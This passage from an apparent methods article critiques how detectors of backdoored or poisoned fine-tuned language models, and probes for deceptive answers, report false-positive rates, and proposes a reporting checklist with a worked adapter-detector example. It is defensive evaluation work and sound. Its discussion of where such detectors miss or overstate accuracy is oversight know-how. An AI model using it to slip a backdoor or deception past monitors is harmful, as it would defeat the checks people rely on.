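That holds only if clean scores follow a bell curve and the tester knows its average and spread exactly. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, up to 20% of clean scores can lie that far above the average. If the tester estimated the average and spread from five clean models, about 7% of new clean models would cross the threshold, even if scores follow a bell curve.

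Other results in the paper give the claim some support, but they don't include a count either. Models trained on a harmless legal persona or on random text had AUROCs of about 0.5, so the score doesn't react to every kind of training. But if those models score like clean ones, about the same share of them should cross the threshold, roughly 2% rather than none. In another test, a clean training run stayed below the threshold throughout.

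It is also unclear whether each case in the AUROC is a prompt or a model. Parekh describes comparing a suspect model's distribution of scores with that of a clean reference, which suggests that the cases may be prompts. If so, the narrow interval around the main result, from 0.997 to 1.000, reflects variation between prompts and may be a poor guide to variation between customers' models.

The abstract also reports an AUROC of 1.000 across four model architectures. In the body of the paper, the AUROC is about 0.82 on one of the four and on some rank-4 LoRA fine-tunes of the main model. Bao and colleagues, who compared CANARY with their own method, measured an AUROC of 0.68 with ordinary controls.

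A small count is much less of a problem when the reader can see it. In an early test of a behavioural detector, Lelle listed the results for all six adapters. One was clean, and another had trained on five poisoned examples without acquiring a working backdoor. Both scored 0.02, and Lelle concluded that the detector doesn't raise false alarms on failed attacks. A reader can see that this conclusion rests on a single adapter and can decide whether to count a failed attack as benign.

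### What a report should contain

Medical researchers have had STARD, a reporting guideline for diagnostic tests, since 2003. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, the 2015 version has 30 items, including how the researchers defined the cutoff, how they handled missing data and how uncertain their estimates are. Researchers who follow STARD also report a table of test results against true conditions. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of AI tools for diagnosing children's lung problems, found that many studies gave too few figures to reconstruct this table.

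A much shorter list would cover most of the problems with fine-tuning detectors:

- **Controls:** the number of benign fine-tunes for each dataset and training recipe.
- **Unit:** whether the rate is per prompt, audit, job or customer.
- **Threshold:** its value, the data used to set it, and whether the tester fixed it before seeing the test scores.
- **Raw counts:** false alarms out of benign cases and catches out of attacks, with any failed or missing audits.
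- **Interval:** a 95% interval or upper limit based on the number of independent fine-tunes.
- **Groups:** separate counts for each kind of control.
- **Labels:** whether "benign" refers to the customer's intent or the model's behaviour, and how the tester checked.

Separate counts for each kind of control matter because a threshold may have the promised FPR on only one kind. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of chat data unrelated to deception, and the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. But according to Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, the probe may partly detect text about deception, because it fires far less on unrelated Alpaca answers. Its FPR on honest answers about lying could therefore be well above 1%.

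The adapter detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues makes a good example, because their paper gives nearly everything on the list. These are the entries for their Llama model, with the limits calculated from their counts:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Controls | 50 LoRA adapters of rank 16, trained on Alpaca (13), Dolly (13), GSM8K (12) and SQuAD-v2 (12) |
| Unit | One adapter, scored once |
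| Threshold | 0.389, set on a fifth of the calibration adapters before the test |
| Raw counts | 0 of 50 benign and 50 of 50 poisoned adapters flagged |
| Interval | FPR below 5.8% and detection rate above 94.2% (separate one-sided 95% limits), for new adapters trained on the same four datasets |
| Groups | No false alarms in any group; upper limits of 21% for Alpaca and Dolly and 22% for GSM8K and SQuAD-v2 |
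| Labels | Benign means trained without poisoned examples, whatever the effect on refusals |

A complete entry for the controls would also give the learning rate and training length. If one adapter in 1,000 were poisoned and the true FPR were 5.8%, its upper limit, fewer than 2% of alarms would be for poisoned adapters, even though the detector made no mistakes in the test.

An abstract can fit the essentials too: "The detector flagged 0 of 50 benign adapters (95% upper limit 5.8%). All the adapters had rank 16, and their training data came from four datasets also used for calibration."
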